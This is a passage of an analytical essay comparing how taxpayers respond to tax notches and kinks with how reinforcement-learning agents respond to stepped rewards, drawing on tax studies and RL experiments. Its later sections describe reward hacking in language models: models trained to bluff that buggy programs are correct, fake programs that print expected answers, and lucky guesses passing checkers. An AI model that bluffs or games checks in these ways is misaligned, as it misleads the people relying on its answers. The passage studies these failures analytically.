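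Similar patterns have appeared in other countries. The slight, statistically insignificant bunching at Pakistan's new kinks after 2008 was all below the thresholds. Kleven and Waseem take this as a sign that some people still treated the kinks as notches. According to Gelber and colleagues, Anagol and his co-authors found lopsided bunching at a kink in South Africa's value added tax, again where the surrounding distribution was fairly flat.

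Other misunderstandings make people respond too little. Some people act as if their average tax rate applied to each extra rupee they earn, which economists call ironing. If Pakistan had used a kink at 500,000 rupees, the rate on each extra rupee would have risen from 10 to 12.5 per cent at that threshold. But a trader's average rate would have risen only from 10 per cent at the threshold to about 10.1 per cent at 520,000 rupees. A trader who looked only at his average rate would hardly have noticed the increase.

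People can also understand the general rule but get a detail wrong. At the Pakistani threshold for the share of income from self-employment, Kleven and Waseem found that almost everyone in the first band on the high-tax side (50 to 52.5 per cent) reported exactly 50 per cent. Some may have lacked proper records and entered the same amount for both types of income. Others may have aimed for the threshold without realising that exactly 50 per cent fell on the high-tax side. They would have made the effort to respond and still paid a tax rate more than 6 percentage points higher on average.

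### The cost of changing jobs or hours

A worker who understands the tax rules may still be unable to find a job with the hours he wants. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011) modelled this problem in *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*. In their model, each employer offers a job with fixed hours. A worker receives one offer and can then spend time and effort looking for a job closer to what he wants. He searches only if the improvement is worth more to him than that time and effort.

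The improvement grows much faster than the tax change. In the standard model, with well-being measured in money, the most that anyone can gain by adjusting to a kink is roughly

gain = ½ × e × x²

where e is the elasticity, x is the fractional fall in what the worker keeps from each extra unit of income, and the gain is a share of earnings valued at the old take-home rate. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 10 per cent fall gives a gain of at most 0.1 per cent, while a 30 per cent fall gives up to 0.9 per cent. Tripling the tax change makes the gain nine times as large, so many more workers should find it worth searching for another job.

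Danish records from 1994 to 2001 fit this prediction. Workers bunched clearly at the threshold for the top tax bracket, where they kept about 30 per cent less of each extra krone. They bunched little where they kept about 10 per cent less, and not at all at smaller kinks. Chetty and colleagues found the same difference across occupations and demographic groups, which makes it unlikely that people near the larger kink cared more about taxes.

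Employers and unions also affected where people bunched. About 60 per cent of Danish wage earners had no deductions, so they all reached the top tax bracket at the same wage. Workers with large deductions reached it at a higher wage, but they also bunched at the lower wage, where their own tax rate did not change. Chetty and colleagues attribute this to wage agreements that suited the majority, which means that some people in the bunch were not responding to their own tax incentives.

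The choices of individual workers can be isolated by looking at people who paid the maximum tax-deductible amount, about 33,000 kroner, into a pension. These people were about 3 per cent of workers, and they entered the top bracket when their wages were 33,000 kroner above the usual threshold. There was a small bunch at that higher wage too, but not among workers with few deductions. Since so few people had a reason to earn exactly that wage, some of them had probably looked for jobs that paid it.

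Self-employed Danes, who can set their own hours, bunched sharply at both small and large kinks. Chetty and colleagues take this to support their view that search costs and fixed hours held back wage earners. The comparison does not fully isolate those costs, because self-employed people may also know more about their taxes and have more opportunity to misreport their income. Even people who can set their own hours do not always respond, since at least half of the self-employed people in dominated regions in Pakistan did not.

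In Norway, by contrast, Kostøl and Myhre found no significant relationship between how much recipients stood to lose at a notch and the share who stayed in the dominated region. That would make sense if people did not know about the notch, or if moving was very easy for some and practically impossible for others. The Danish pattern suggests that many workers faced a difficulty somewhere in between. It could also partly reflect attention, because people may take more care over a rule when more money is at stake, as Morrison and Taubinsky found in work that Kostøl and Myhre cite.

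Another way to measure adjustment costs is to observe how people respond when an incentive disappears. Gelber, Jones and Sacks (2020), in *Estimating Adjustment Frictions Using Nonlinear Budget Sets*, compare bunching at the Earnings Test before and after a change in the size of the kink. If people could adjust without any cost, bunching would immediately match the new incentive, but people stay where they are when the cost of adjusting exceeds the gain. A smaller change in bunching therefore implies a larger adjustment cost.

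Gelber, Jones and Sacks (2017) report in the working-paper version of their study, *Estimating Earnings Adjustment Frictions*, that people continued to bunch at the old limit after the Earnings Test stopped applying to them. They estimate an elasticity of 0.35 and a fixed adjustment cost of about $280. An early version, *Earnings Adjustment Frictions*, reports that the vast majority of the adjustment happened within three years.

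The American estimate of the adjustment cost, $280, is about 1.6 per cent of the 2019 earnings limit. A Pakistani trader on 301,000 rupees could have gained 6,575 rupees, or about 2.2 per cent of his income, by moving down to the cutoff. He would have moved if his adjustment cost had been a similar share of his income to the American one. The traders who stayed just above the notch therefore probably had higher costs or did not know what they were losing. But the American estimate comes from people who were already at the limit, so they had managed to adjust at least once. People who never managed to adjust may have had much higher costs.

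The $280 may also include the effort of finding out about a policy, as well as the trouble of changing jobs. The early version counts that effort among the barriers people face, and someone who still kept to the old limit may not have known that it no longer applied. The 2020 study assumes that people understood the Earnings Test. If some of them thought it was a notch, as Gelber and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper, they had a much stronger reason to bunch than that study allows for, and the elasticity of 0.35 may be too high.

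### Few incomes to choose from

In models with adjustment costs, people can reach a suitable income by incurring a cost. In the model by Anagol and colleagues, as Gelber and colleagues describe it, each person has a target income but has to choose from a sparse menu of incomes scattered around it.

When a person has few options, a dominated income can be the best one available. Suppose a trader can accept one of two contracts, which would bring his income to 485,000 or 512,000 rupees. Under the old Pakistani schedule, he would keep 436,500 rupees with the first and 448,000 with the second. He might reasonably take the second, although it puts him in the dominated region. If a third contract would bring his income to 499,000, he could keep 449,100 and do less work. An economist looking at his tax return would see only the 512,000 rupees and could not tell whether the third contract had been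 available.

The sparse menu also spreads out the bunching in the model. With only a few options, some people land well below a notch and others stay above it, even though they understand the rules.

Professional help may give a firm more ways to adjust its reported income, for instance if an accountant knows which expenses it can deduct or when it can record a sale. Anagol and his co-authors found that South African firms with paid tax practitioners bunched more sharply than other firms, and they attribute the difference mainly to lower frictions rather than a higher elasticity. This suggests that firms without help would have responded in much the same way if they had been able to. But firms choose whether to pay for advice, and those that do may already keep better records or have more control over their reported income, so the comparison does not show how much a practitioner would help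 a firm that has none.

### Honesty, norms and the wish to work

Some people may stay in a dominated region by choice. A trader who learns his income only after the tax year has ended may refuse to under-report it. Others may feel they ought to pay their share of tax, or may enjoy their work enough that an extra day off would not benefit them. Better information and more flexible jobs would not change how any of these people behave.

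Honesty is a more plausible reason for staying in a dominated region among self-employed people than among wage earners, whose employers reported their wages. Self-employed people had much more opportunity to understate their income, and fewer of them stayed in dominated regions. Some probably left by under-reporting, and some of those who stayed may have been unwilling to do that.

Kleven and Waseem suggest that the elasticities they found may be small partly because people who file returns in Pakistan are unusually honest, but they doubt that this is a sufficient explanation. An audit study in Denmark, where people generally think it right to pay taxes, found a great deal of evasion wherever the authorities were unlikely to detect it. Self-employed people in that study evaded a lot of tax but hardly changed the amount when their tax rate rose. Likewise, a trader might hide a third of his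 income every year without checking where the notch is, so staying above a notch is not a sign of honesty.

Other evidence counts against honesty as the main explanation. Honesty does not obviously explain why experienced filers make fewer dominated choices than new ones. In Norway, employers reported people's earnings directly, and a letter explaining the rule more than doubled the response. People who got no letter had no moral reason to keep their earnings near a limit that the government had abolished.

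The Norwegian study leaves more room for other preferences. The elasticity that Kostøl and Myhre observed among uninformed recipients was 0.30 below the frictionless elasticity, and the letter closed 0.09 of that gap. They attribute the remaining 0.21 to other frictions, but they obtained that figure by subtraction and did not measure any of those frictions separately. It could include fixed hours and unread letters, but also people who valued their work for its own sake. Kostøl and Myhre suggest that the part of the unresponsive share that persists over time may reflect lasting traits such as ability or preferences. Premise 2 therefore has direct support for the part of the non-response that information removed, but for the rest it relies on the assumption that people wanted to move and could not.

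## How reinforcement learning responds to a step in the reward

An agent that trains on the step itself does not have to know the rule, so premise 3 is fairly safe for that agent. But the step affects training only if one of the agent's attempts happens to cross it, which makes premise 4 much harder to defend.

### A robot arm and a five-metre line

Suppose a robot arm throws a ball and earns a reward of 1 if the ball lands at least 5 metres away, and 0 otherwise. To save energy, the developer subtracts 0.1 for every metre thrown. The policy has one adjustable number, the mean distance m, which cannot go below zero. The distances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around m, with a standard deviation s of 1 metre. The arm explores through this random variation.

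A basic training method, the policy gradient, adjusts m as follows.

1. The arm throws the ball a distance x and receives a reward.
2. The algorithm multiplies the reward by (x − m)/s², so a rewarded throw that went further than the mean counts in favour of a larger m.
3. It averages these products over many throws and moves m slightly in the direction of the average.

Setting the energy charge aside, throws that fall short contribute zero to the average. If the mean is 3 metres, about 2.3 per cent of throws cross the line, and they land 2.37 metres beyond the mean on average. Multiplying the two gives 0.054. For any threshold c, the average works out at

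pull = φ((c − m)/s) / s

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The energy charge reduces this by a constant k, here 0.1. The mean therefore rises when the pull is greater than 0.1 and falls when it is smaller.

| Mean distance (metres) | Throws that cross the line | Pull | Pull minus energy charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.0001 | −0.100 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.054 | −0.046 |
| 3.34 | 4.8% | 0.100 | 0 |
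| 4 | 15.9% | 0.242 | +0.142 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.399 | +0.299 |
| 6.66 | 95.2% | 0.100 | 0 |
| 7 | 97.7% | 0.054 | −0.046 |

The threshold appears in the formula for the pull but in none of the three training steps. If the developer moved the line to 5.2 metres, some throws would stop earning the reward and the average would change, even if no one announced the new rule. In Norway, by contrast, many benefit recipients who got no letter ended the year closer to the old earnings limit.

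A policy that starts at 4 metres, 1 metre short of the line, lengthens its throws to 6.66 metres. There the arm earns 0.95 per throw on average and loses 0.67 in energy, a net gain of almost 0.29. A policy that starts at 3 metres makes a net loss of about 0.28. It would also do better past the line, but the algorithm shortens its throws because each small reduction saves more in energy than it loses in reward from successful throws. The policy ends up near zero metres, where it earns nothing.

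A trader can look up the cutoff and compare his present income with one 20,000 rupees lower, without trying the incomes in between. The policy gradient, however, uses only the throws the arm makes, and most of them land near the current mean. It estimates whether a slightly longer throw would be better, and at 3 metres it would not be.

Without the energy charge, the pull would be positive everywhere and no policy would retreat. A policy could still take a very long time to advance, because with a mean of zero only about one throw in 3.5 million would reach the line.

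The amount of random variation, s, affects both whether a policy crosses the line and where it settles. If s were 0.1 metres, a policy that crossed would settle only 0.27 metres beyond the line, and about 0.3 per cent of its throws would fall short instead of 5 per cent. But because the normal curve is symmetric, it would also have to start within 0.27 metres of the line to cross. If s were more than about 4 metres, the pull would be weaker than the energy charge everywhere, and the mean would fall from any starting point. Many algorithms also adjust s during training. More variation raises the success rate of a policy below the line and lowers that of a policy above it, so the reward favours wide variation before crossing and consistent throws afterwards.

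This also changes what bunching would look like. Taxpayers who respond to a notch mostly pile up right beside it. With s at 1 metre, 95 per cent of the arm's throws cross the line, but only about 7 per cent land in the first half metre beyond it. Someone looking for a sharp pile at the threshold would conclude that the arm had hardly responded.

### When a stepped reward is easier to learn

If the developer gave the arm a small reward for every metre, the incentive would be the same from every starting point. A study at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, nonetheless found a stepped reward easier to learn from than smooth ones. In *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams*, Wulff and Lasheen (2026) trained two agents to adjust the equipment that splits each packet of protons into three matching ones. They tried several rewards and report that the agents reached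 the best settings faster with a stepwise reward than with comparable continuous ones. They give no figures for this comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

The reward penalised every adjustment, and the penalty fell in several steps as the three packets became more alike. Reaching the target earned 100 points and ended the episode. In 50 simulated tests, the agent that adjusted the timing of the electric fields reached the target every time, after 3.6 adjustments on average.

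The set-up made the steps easy to cross. Each timing setting started at most 10 degrees from its correct value, and a single adjustment could change it by up to 10 degrees, so even random adjustments would sometimes have moved the agent into a better band or onto the target. The agent could also tell from the bands which direction was an improvement. The study is evidence that a step doesn't have to slow learning when exploration regularly crosses it, but this may not hold for a single step far from the starting policy.

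Smooth rewards may affect the speed of training more than its result. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites work by Li and co-authors on language models that write code. Rewarding the models for each test passed, instead of only for passing all of them, sped up early training but did not reliably raise the final pass rate.

### Groups in which every sample fails

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each task, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a passing answer gets a reward of 1 and a failing answer gets 0. If one answer in a group of 16 passes, the average is 0.0625. The passing answer's reward is 0.9375 above the average, so that answer becomes more likely. Each failing answer's reward is 0.0625 below the average, so those answers become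 less likely. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, and the group contributes nothing to the update.

The same happens when all 16 pass, but then the model has little left to learn on that task. An all-fail group is a bigger problem, because the model has not mastered the task. If the robot arm threw in groups of 16 from a mean of 3 metres, 69 per cent of the groups would contain no throw that crossed the line.

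An agent's chance of finding a rare action depends almost entirely on the action's initial probability. Over 10,000 groups of 16, the agent produces 160,000 samples. An action with a probability of one in a thousand appears about 160 times, while one with a probability of one in a million has about a 15 per cent chance of appearing at all. An even chance of seeing the rarer action at least once would take more than 43,000 groups. These figures assume that the probability stays constant until the action first succeeds, but training on other tasks could raise or lower it.

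A first success does not settle the matter either, because the update from a rare action is small on average. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate the average push that a group gives towards one of two answers as

push = (n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × reward gap

where n is the number of samples in the group, h is the probability of the answer, and the reward gap is how much more it earns on average than the other answer. With 16 samples and a gap of 1, the push is 3.75 when the answer has a probability of one half, and 0.015 when the probability is one in a thousand. An answer that pays well can therefore remain rare for a long time before it spreads quickly.

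Ding (2026), in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, measured how often groups fail completely in practice and tested a way to rescue them. He trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on competition-style mathematics problems, using 32 problems per training step and 16 answers per problem. Over the first 1,000 steps of five runs, every answer scored zero in 10,864 groups, about 7 per cent of the total.

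For each of these "cliff" groups, the training program attached a small add-on to the model and briefly trained the add-on on the worked solution. The model then tried the problem again with the add-on. In 43 per cent of the groups, at least one new answer passed. Usually only one of the 16 did, but that was enough to make the rewards differ. The program put the successful answers into the group, updated the model itself by ordinary reinforcement learning and discarded the add-on.

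Ding compared the results with five runs that had the same settings but no add-on. He tested both versions on four sets of mathematics problems, allowing between 1 and 16 attempts at each problem. Across all 16 combinations, the best scores averaged 59.9 per cent with the add-on and 56.1 per cent without it. The version with the add-on did at least as well as the other in every combination.

As in the Norwegian experiment with the letter, researchers removed one barrier and the response increased, which is evidence that the barrier had been limiting it. But some of the gain here may come from the extra attempts, since the ordinary runs did not get a second set of answers to the problems they had failed. The result also comes from one small model and one collection of problems.

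Ordinary training can still make some progress on such problems. The model uses the same parameters for every task, so practice on easier problems can make a first success on a harder one more likely. Ding points out that standard GRPO has no other way to improve on them.

The consequences for reward hacking depend on which route to the reward the model finds first. Developers can supply worked solutions to a mathematics problem, but they are unlikely to supply examples of an exploit they do not know about, so the model has to find it by chance. However, the exploit may be far easier to find this way than the real solution. Ding warns that a guess is more likely to pass a checker when there are few possible answers. If only ten answers are possible, a model that guesses at random will often get at least one right in a group of 16 attempts, even if it cannot solve the problem.

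### Two ways to earn a reward

Bottman and Oblomkov studied a case where the exploit is common from the start, so exploration is not the obstacle. A language model has to judge whether a short program is correct. If it answers that the program is correct, it earns a fixed reward b without any check. If it answers that the program has a bug, it must also give an input on which the program fails. It then earns a larger reward r if a checker confirms the failure, and nothing otherwise.

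If the program has a bug, a model that calls it correct is bluffing and always receives a reward of b. A model that honestly looks for a failing input receives r with probability p, so its average reward is pr. In a GRPO group with both kinds of answer, the update favours the honest one if pr is greater than b. Before training, one of the tested models found a valid failing input in 73.5 per cent of its attempts. If r is 1, that model does better by being honest when b is 0.6 and by bluffing when b is 0.8.

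They tried this with programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, using models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In the mathematics version, the model received the fixed reward for answering "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest type of answer in at most 20 per cent of the cases where it should have. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. In this respect the models behaved much as an economist would expect of people without frictions, since they moved towards whichever answer earned more reward on average.

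When pr/b was slightly below 1, the outcome was less predictable. In one set of logic puzzles, the ratio started at 0.95, so bluffing yielded slightly more reward. Four runs that began 99 per cent honest fell to between 6 and 48 per cent, then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent. As honest attempts became rarer, their success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which brought pr/b above 1, so honesty then yielded more reward than bluffing.

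To check this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery. An honest attempt now won r with a fixed probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not it was valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but the model gained nothing by improving. All four lottery runs at 0.95 collapsed. Nine pairs of runs, each with one checker run and one lottery run, started below 1. Five of the checker runs stayed honest or recovered, two ended in between and two collapsed, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

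Recovery is possible only while honest attempts still occur. Once every answer in a group is a bluff, all the answers earn the same reward, and the group provides no training signal even if honest answers would now earn more. Bottman and Oblomkov describe the collapse as permanent if this happens before the success rate has risen far enough. Chance can determine whether a run recovers. Two runs that started with the ratio at 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps. One then fell further than the other at first, but it recovered and the other did not.

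The model's earlier training also matters. On harder logic puzzles, with a ratio of 0.92, the share of honest answers in three runs fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and ended at 20 to 47 per cent. Bottman and Oblomkov then trained the same model with rewards only for valid proofs before switching to the reward used in those runs. In three runs, the honest share never fell below 67 per cent. The earlier training had raised the model's success rate from 0.66 to 0.77, so the honest answer now earned more reward on average than the bluff.

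These experiments complicate premise 4 because the same step can produce opposite results in agents that start from different policies. Predicting the result requires knowing the size of the reward, how often the agent already succeeds, and whether it will keep trying while it improves. The evidence is limited because many of the results that locate the break-even point come from single runs, and no one has tested the pattern on much larger models.

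### Rewards that affect the wrong task

A change in the reward for one task can alter a model's answers to another. In the programming experiment, about half of the programs had no bug. Rewarding the model for calling these programs correct also made it more likely to call buggy programs correct. When pr/b was 1.25, honesty should have been the better choice, but one model identified only 26 per cent of the buggy programs after ten training steps. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained it on buggy programs alone, it identified 92 per cent. But by step 30 this version was calling every correct program buggy, whereas before training it had recognised 80 per cent of them as correct.

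A very large reward for finding bugs had a similar side effect. With pr/b at 2, both models tested still recognised nearly four-fifths of correct programs after 100 steps, about as many as before or slightly more. With the ratio at 3, they recognised only 45 and 52 per cent. A step reward that is too large can therefore lead the agent to behave as if the reward applied in cases where it does not.

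Training could make the model bluff without removing the information it needed to answer honestly. In the easier logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before training, to distinguish statements that followed from the given facts from statements that did not. After the model had collapsed into bluffing, the same classifier still ranked the two kinds correctly in 92 to 99 per cent of random pairs.

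### The penalty for leaving the starting policy

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when training moves a model away from its starting policy. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, explains that this penalty helps preserve the model's knowledge of language. It can also keep the model from adopting an exploit that would earn more reward, even if the model has found it many times.

The penalty for an action is a weight multiplied by ln(p/p₀), where p₀ is the action's starting probability and p its new one. At the best policy, the reward minus this penalty must be the same for every action. Otherwise the model could do better by moving some probability from an action with a lower net reward to one with a higher net reward. If there are two actions, an exploit and an ordinary answer, this condition gives

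new odds of the exploit = starting odds × exp(reward gap / penalty weight)

With a reward gap of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the exponential is exp(10), or about 22,000, and small changes to the weight change it greatly. An exploit with an initial probability of one in a thousand then has odds of about 22 to 1, or a probability of 96 per cent. One with an initial probability of one in a million has odds of 0.022 to 1, or a probability of about 2 per cent.

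| Penalty weight | Exploit that began at one in a thousand | Exploit that began at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

The figures can be explained by comparing the penalty with the reward. At a weight of 0.1, always using an exploit with an initial probability of one in a thousand carries a penalty of 0.1 × ln(1,000), or 0.69, which is less than the reward of 1. If the initial probability is one in a million, the penalty is 1.38, which exceeds the reward. The best policy therefore uses that exploit only occasionally, even though each use earns the full reward.

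These are the probabilities in the best possible policy, which training may not reach. The exploit that began at one in a million probably won't appear in the first 10,000 groups, and the penalty would keep it rare even if it did. Without the penalty, the exploit would be just as unlikely to appear, but it could become common once it did. Some developers leave the penalty out, as Ding did in the mathematics experiment.

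Xu analyses how sensitive optimal policies are to small changes in the reward. Suppose a coding agent can earn a reward of 1 either with a program that converts dates or with a fake one that prints the expected answers. Any mixture of the two is optimal. If the developer adds 0.01 for shorter programs and the fake one is shorter, the only optimal policy is to write the fake one every time. Xu proves that jumps like this can occur whenever several actions tie for the best reward, and argues that they help explain why a minor adjustment to a model's training can abruptly change its style or safety.

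People with frictions would ignore such a small gain, as many Danish workers did with small tax changes. According to Xu, an agent that fully optimised the reward would respond to it. But he also proves that the jump disappears if the developer adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, because the probabilities can then change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the reward. The penalty for leaving the starting policy has a similar effect. If that penalty has a weight of 0.1, an agent that was equally likely to write either program would write the fake one about 52.5 per cent of the time when offered an extra reward of 0.01 for it.

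Xu's proofs cover which policy is best, but not how long training would take to reach it. By Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, a reward gap of 0.01 gives a hundredth of the push of a gap of 1. With so small a gap, training might end long before the agent reached the theoretically optimal policy.

### Human frictions and their nearest counterparts

An all-fail group is the closest thing in training to a trader who has not noticed a notch, since in both cases the incentive exists but has no effect. People may pay more attention to a rule when it costs them more, but multiplying the reward by 100 has no effect on a group in which every sample earns zero. Even after one sample succeeds, standard GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which cancels out the size of the reward. The Norwegian letter worked by explaining the rule. An agent in training needs a successful attempt, so an explanation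 helps only if it makes one more likely.

Misperception has a less exact counterpart in reinforcement learning, where training on one task can change a model's behaviour on another. The coding models with the largest rewards for finding bugs reported bugs that did not exist, much as a claimant who mistakes a kink for a notch responds to a penalty that does not exist. But the claimant has a false belief that an explanation could correct, whereas the models changed their answers because training on one kind of program also altered their response to the other. Some Danish wage earners are a closer match. They bunched at a threshold that did not apply to them, because wage agreements suited most of their colleagues.

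Adjustment costs most resemble the penalty for leaving the starting policy, because both can outweigh a real gain. A larger reward gap does help overcome this penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.1, doubling the gap from 1 to 2 would raise the optimal probability of the one-in-a-million exploit from 2 per cent to 99.8 per cent. But someone who changes jobs faces most of the adjustment cost at the time of the move and can then keep the benefit for years, whereas the penalty applies throughout training and depends on how unlikely the new behaviour was at the start. A developer can also remove the penalty by changing one setting, but no government can remove the cost of finding another job.

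A worker who can choose between only two contracts is in a similar position to a policy whose samples are all alike, because the better option is not available to either. However, the worker's choices come from employers and do not shrink because he turned one down, whereas the agent's come from its own policy, which each update can narrow. In the bluffing experiments, honest attempts disappeared partly because bluffing had earned more reward earlier in training, and after that no increase in the reward for honesty could bring them back.

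Honesty is the hardest friction to match in a trained model. A trader who refuses to under-report gives up money for something he values. A language model can look just as honest at the start, because its earlier training may have made fake programs unlikely. But a low starting probability adds nothing to the reward. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, training will tend to make fake programs more common once one succeeds, unless another answer earns as much reward.

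Percentages also mean different things for traders and trained agents. If 70 per cent of traders stay in a dominated region, each has his own records, customers and beliefs, whereas a hundred runs of one trained policy share a single training history. If the policy never reached the far side of the step during training, nearly all the runs will miss it, and if it got there early, nearly all may cross. Bottman and Oblomkov's clearest collapses left at most 3 per cent of answers honest, while runs slightly above the break-even ratio on the easier logic puzzles ended with 94 to 98 per cent honest.

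Whether premise 4 holds for agents that train on a step therefore depends partly on how often the starting policy already crosses the step. The premise is plausible if the policy crosses once in a thousand attempts and the penalty for changing it is weak, because the remaining barriers are small compared with the frictions that kept most Pakistani taxpayers in dominated regions. If the policy crosses only once in a million attempts, the premise is probably false, because the agent is unlikely to encounter the reward in 160,000 attempts.

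## Artificial agents in simulated economies and choice experiments

No published study appears to have tested how agents trained by reinforcement learning respond to a notch. The closest experiments with trained agents use kinks or have no threshold, and the one known experiment with a notch describes it to a language model in a prompt.

### Simulated workers who learned to time their income

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, trained simulated workers under a tax system. In their main experiments, four or ten workers moved around a two-dimensional world, gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for coins. Each simulation covered ten tax years of 100 time steps each. A worker's reward increased with the coins it had left after tax and decreased with the labour it had done.

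A planner, also a learning program, set the tax rates at the start of each year. Each rate applied only to the income within its bracket, so the schedule had kinks but no notches.

Workers with high incomes learned to earn more in some years and less in others, which saves tax when a middle bracket has the highest rate. Suppose the rate is 10 per cent on the first 39 coins, 50 per cent on the next 121, and 10 per cent on anything above 160. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 128.8 coins in total. If it earns nothing in the first year and 320 coins in the second, it pays only 80.4, because the 50 per cent rate applies to 121 coins instead of 242. These rates are invented, but on average the planner also set its highest rates between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on either side.

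Zheng and colleagues found that the workers paid less tax than they would have by earning the same average income evenly. An earlier version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) had already reported this behaviour. It did not appear under a schedule modelled on American federal income tax, where rates rise with income and uneven earnings are therefore taxed more. With a rate of 10 per cent up to 160 coins and 50 per cent above, the same worker would pay 32 coins by earning evenly and 96 by alternating. The workers therefore used the strategy when it lowered their tax and avoided it when it would have raised it, which is better evidence of optimisation than the strategy alone.

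The researchers compared the workers' tax with the tax on an even income, not with the lowest tax the workers could have paid, so the comparison does not show how much of the available saving they took. The researchers also counted incomes by whole brackets, which is too coarse to show bunching at a bracket's edge.

Alternating did the workers little harm, even in a year without income, because their reward depended on the coins they had accumulated. A trader with rent to pay would need savings to do the same, and might reasonably prefer a steady income even if it meant a higher tax bill.

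The workers also had help that taxpayers do not get. A badly trained worker facing the full cost of labour and tax from the start could lose so much that it learned not to work. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues phased in labour costs first and taxes afterwards. They also exposed the workers to a wide range of random tax rates and rewarded them for keeping some randomness in their actions. Training used a billion samples, or millions of simulated tax years. Rawat reports that Curry and co-authors met the same problem in a larger simulated economy with 100 workers and 10 firms, where the agents learned nothing useful until the researchers trained the different types in stages.

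This is good evidence for premise 3 in agents that train on a tax schedule, but weaker evidence for premise 4, because the researchers removed a barrier that might have stopped the workers from learning.

A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. In an economy where each worker made a single decision about how much to work, the planner's tax rates closely matched the theoretical optimum, which economists derive by assuming that everyone responds as well as possible. This match would be surprising if the workers had responded badly.

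A regression on the four-worker economy gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but this can't be compared with the Pakistani estimates because the researchers had decided how much the workers disliked labour, and because the workers affected one another. When the rate on incomes from 204 to 510 coins rose, the most skilled worker bought fewer materials, and two workers who earned too little to pay that rate lost income.

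### Households that drifted away from the right answer

A trained agent can also get worse at a problem it has already solved. Kaplowitz (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, simulated 50 households that decided each quarter how much to spend and save. The households faced no tax threshold, but they learned from the consequences of their choices.

Each household used a neural network to estimate how much its savings would be worth to it in the future.

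1. It chose the level of spending that looked best according to the estimate.
2. It found out whether it would have a job in the next quarter.
3. It compared the value of its new situation with what it had expected, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference.

Kaplowitz started every household with an estimate very close to the correct one, so any later mistakes came from learning. In one test, two households began with a job and the same savings, then one was unemployed for four quarters while the other stayed in work. Afterwards, the household that had been unemployed planned to spend less when its savings were low than a household that solved the problem exactly, while the one that had stayed in work planned to spend too much.

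People show a similar dependence on the past. Kaplowitz cites Ganong and co-authors, who studied unemployed Americans during the Covid-19 recession. Those who previously had little in the bank spent 53 cents of each extra dollar of benefits, while those who previously had more spent 29 cents. The extra benefits were large enough that neither group needed to borrow, so the standard model predicts little difference between them. In the simulation, the figures were 50 and 34 cents.

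The other simulated results match the human findings less closely. The simulated gap was only weakly significant, and it disappeared when Kaplowitz divided the households by their savings after 15 or more quarters of learning. Past unemployment reduced spending in the simulation, as Malmendier and Shen had found in people, but the estimated effect was 0.038, compared with 0.28 in the human data. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the simulation used quarterly data and the human study used data from every second year.

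The errors lasted for years of simulated time. After 50 quarters, the households still tended to spend more than in the exact solution. In a single longer run, the spending plan moved away from the correct one and had mostly returned to it by quarter 240 (60 years).

Rawat discusses this work as an example of using reinforcement learning to model bounded rationality, meaning decisions made with limited information or computing power. He contrasts it with a study by Shi, in which an agent's saving rule converged on the rational one. Kaplowitz's households are still converging. Rawat also cites Kuriksha, who found similar departures from rational behaviour in another simulated economy. Rawat concludes that these departures come from estimating future value and not from a particular network design.

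These errors resemble misperception, since each household acted sensibly on an estimate distorted by its own experience. They matter less for an agent that trains on millions of attempts, as Zheng and colleagues' workers did, than for one that keeps adjusting to a few recent outcomes. The second kind of agent could cross a profitable threshold, have a run of bad luck and then avoid crossing it again.

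### A language model at a tax notch

DeBacker and Ghenis (2026), in *What can LLMs tell us about the ETI?* (the elasticity of taxable income), gave language models a task with a real notch. The task copied an online experiment with 522 people, which Pfeil, Kasper and colleagues describe in *Tax System Design, Tax Reform, and Labor Supply*. The models had no training on the task, and the incentive appeared only in a prompt.

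In each of 16 rounds, the prompt gave the number of hours the model could work, from 14 to 30, the pay of $20 an hour, and the tax rules. Some rounds had a flat tax. In others, the rate was 25 per cent for anyone who worked up to 20 hours and 50 per cent of all income for anyone who worked more.

With the notch, someone who works 20 hours earns $400 and keeps $300. At 21 hours he earns $420 and keeps $210. He keeps $300 again only at 30 hours, the maximum, so every choice above 20 hours is in the dominated region.

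| Share below the notch | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| With the notch | 78–88% | 89–97% |
| With a flat tax | 46–54% | 45–52% |

DeBacker and Ghenis label these figures as the share working less than 20 hours, but they probably also counted those working exactly 20, since that was often the best choice.

Taking the middle of each range, 50 per cent of people worked more than 20 hours under a flat tax and 17 per cent did so with the notch, which suggests that roughly a third of those who should have moved did not. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 51.5 and 7 per cent, or about one in seven. The model responded more completely than people did, which is consistent with the argument. But it still made a fair number of dominated choices, even though it had only one rule to read and a short calculation to do, and didn't need an employer's agreement.

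The human figure of about a third is also well below the 50 to 90 per cent that Kleven and Waseem found in Pakistan. Participants in the experiment saw the schedule and could choose their hours freely, which would have removed several frictions. Crossing the notch also cost them 25 per cent of gross income, compared with 2.5 per cent in Pakistan.

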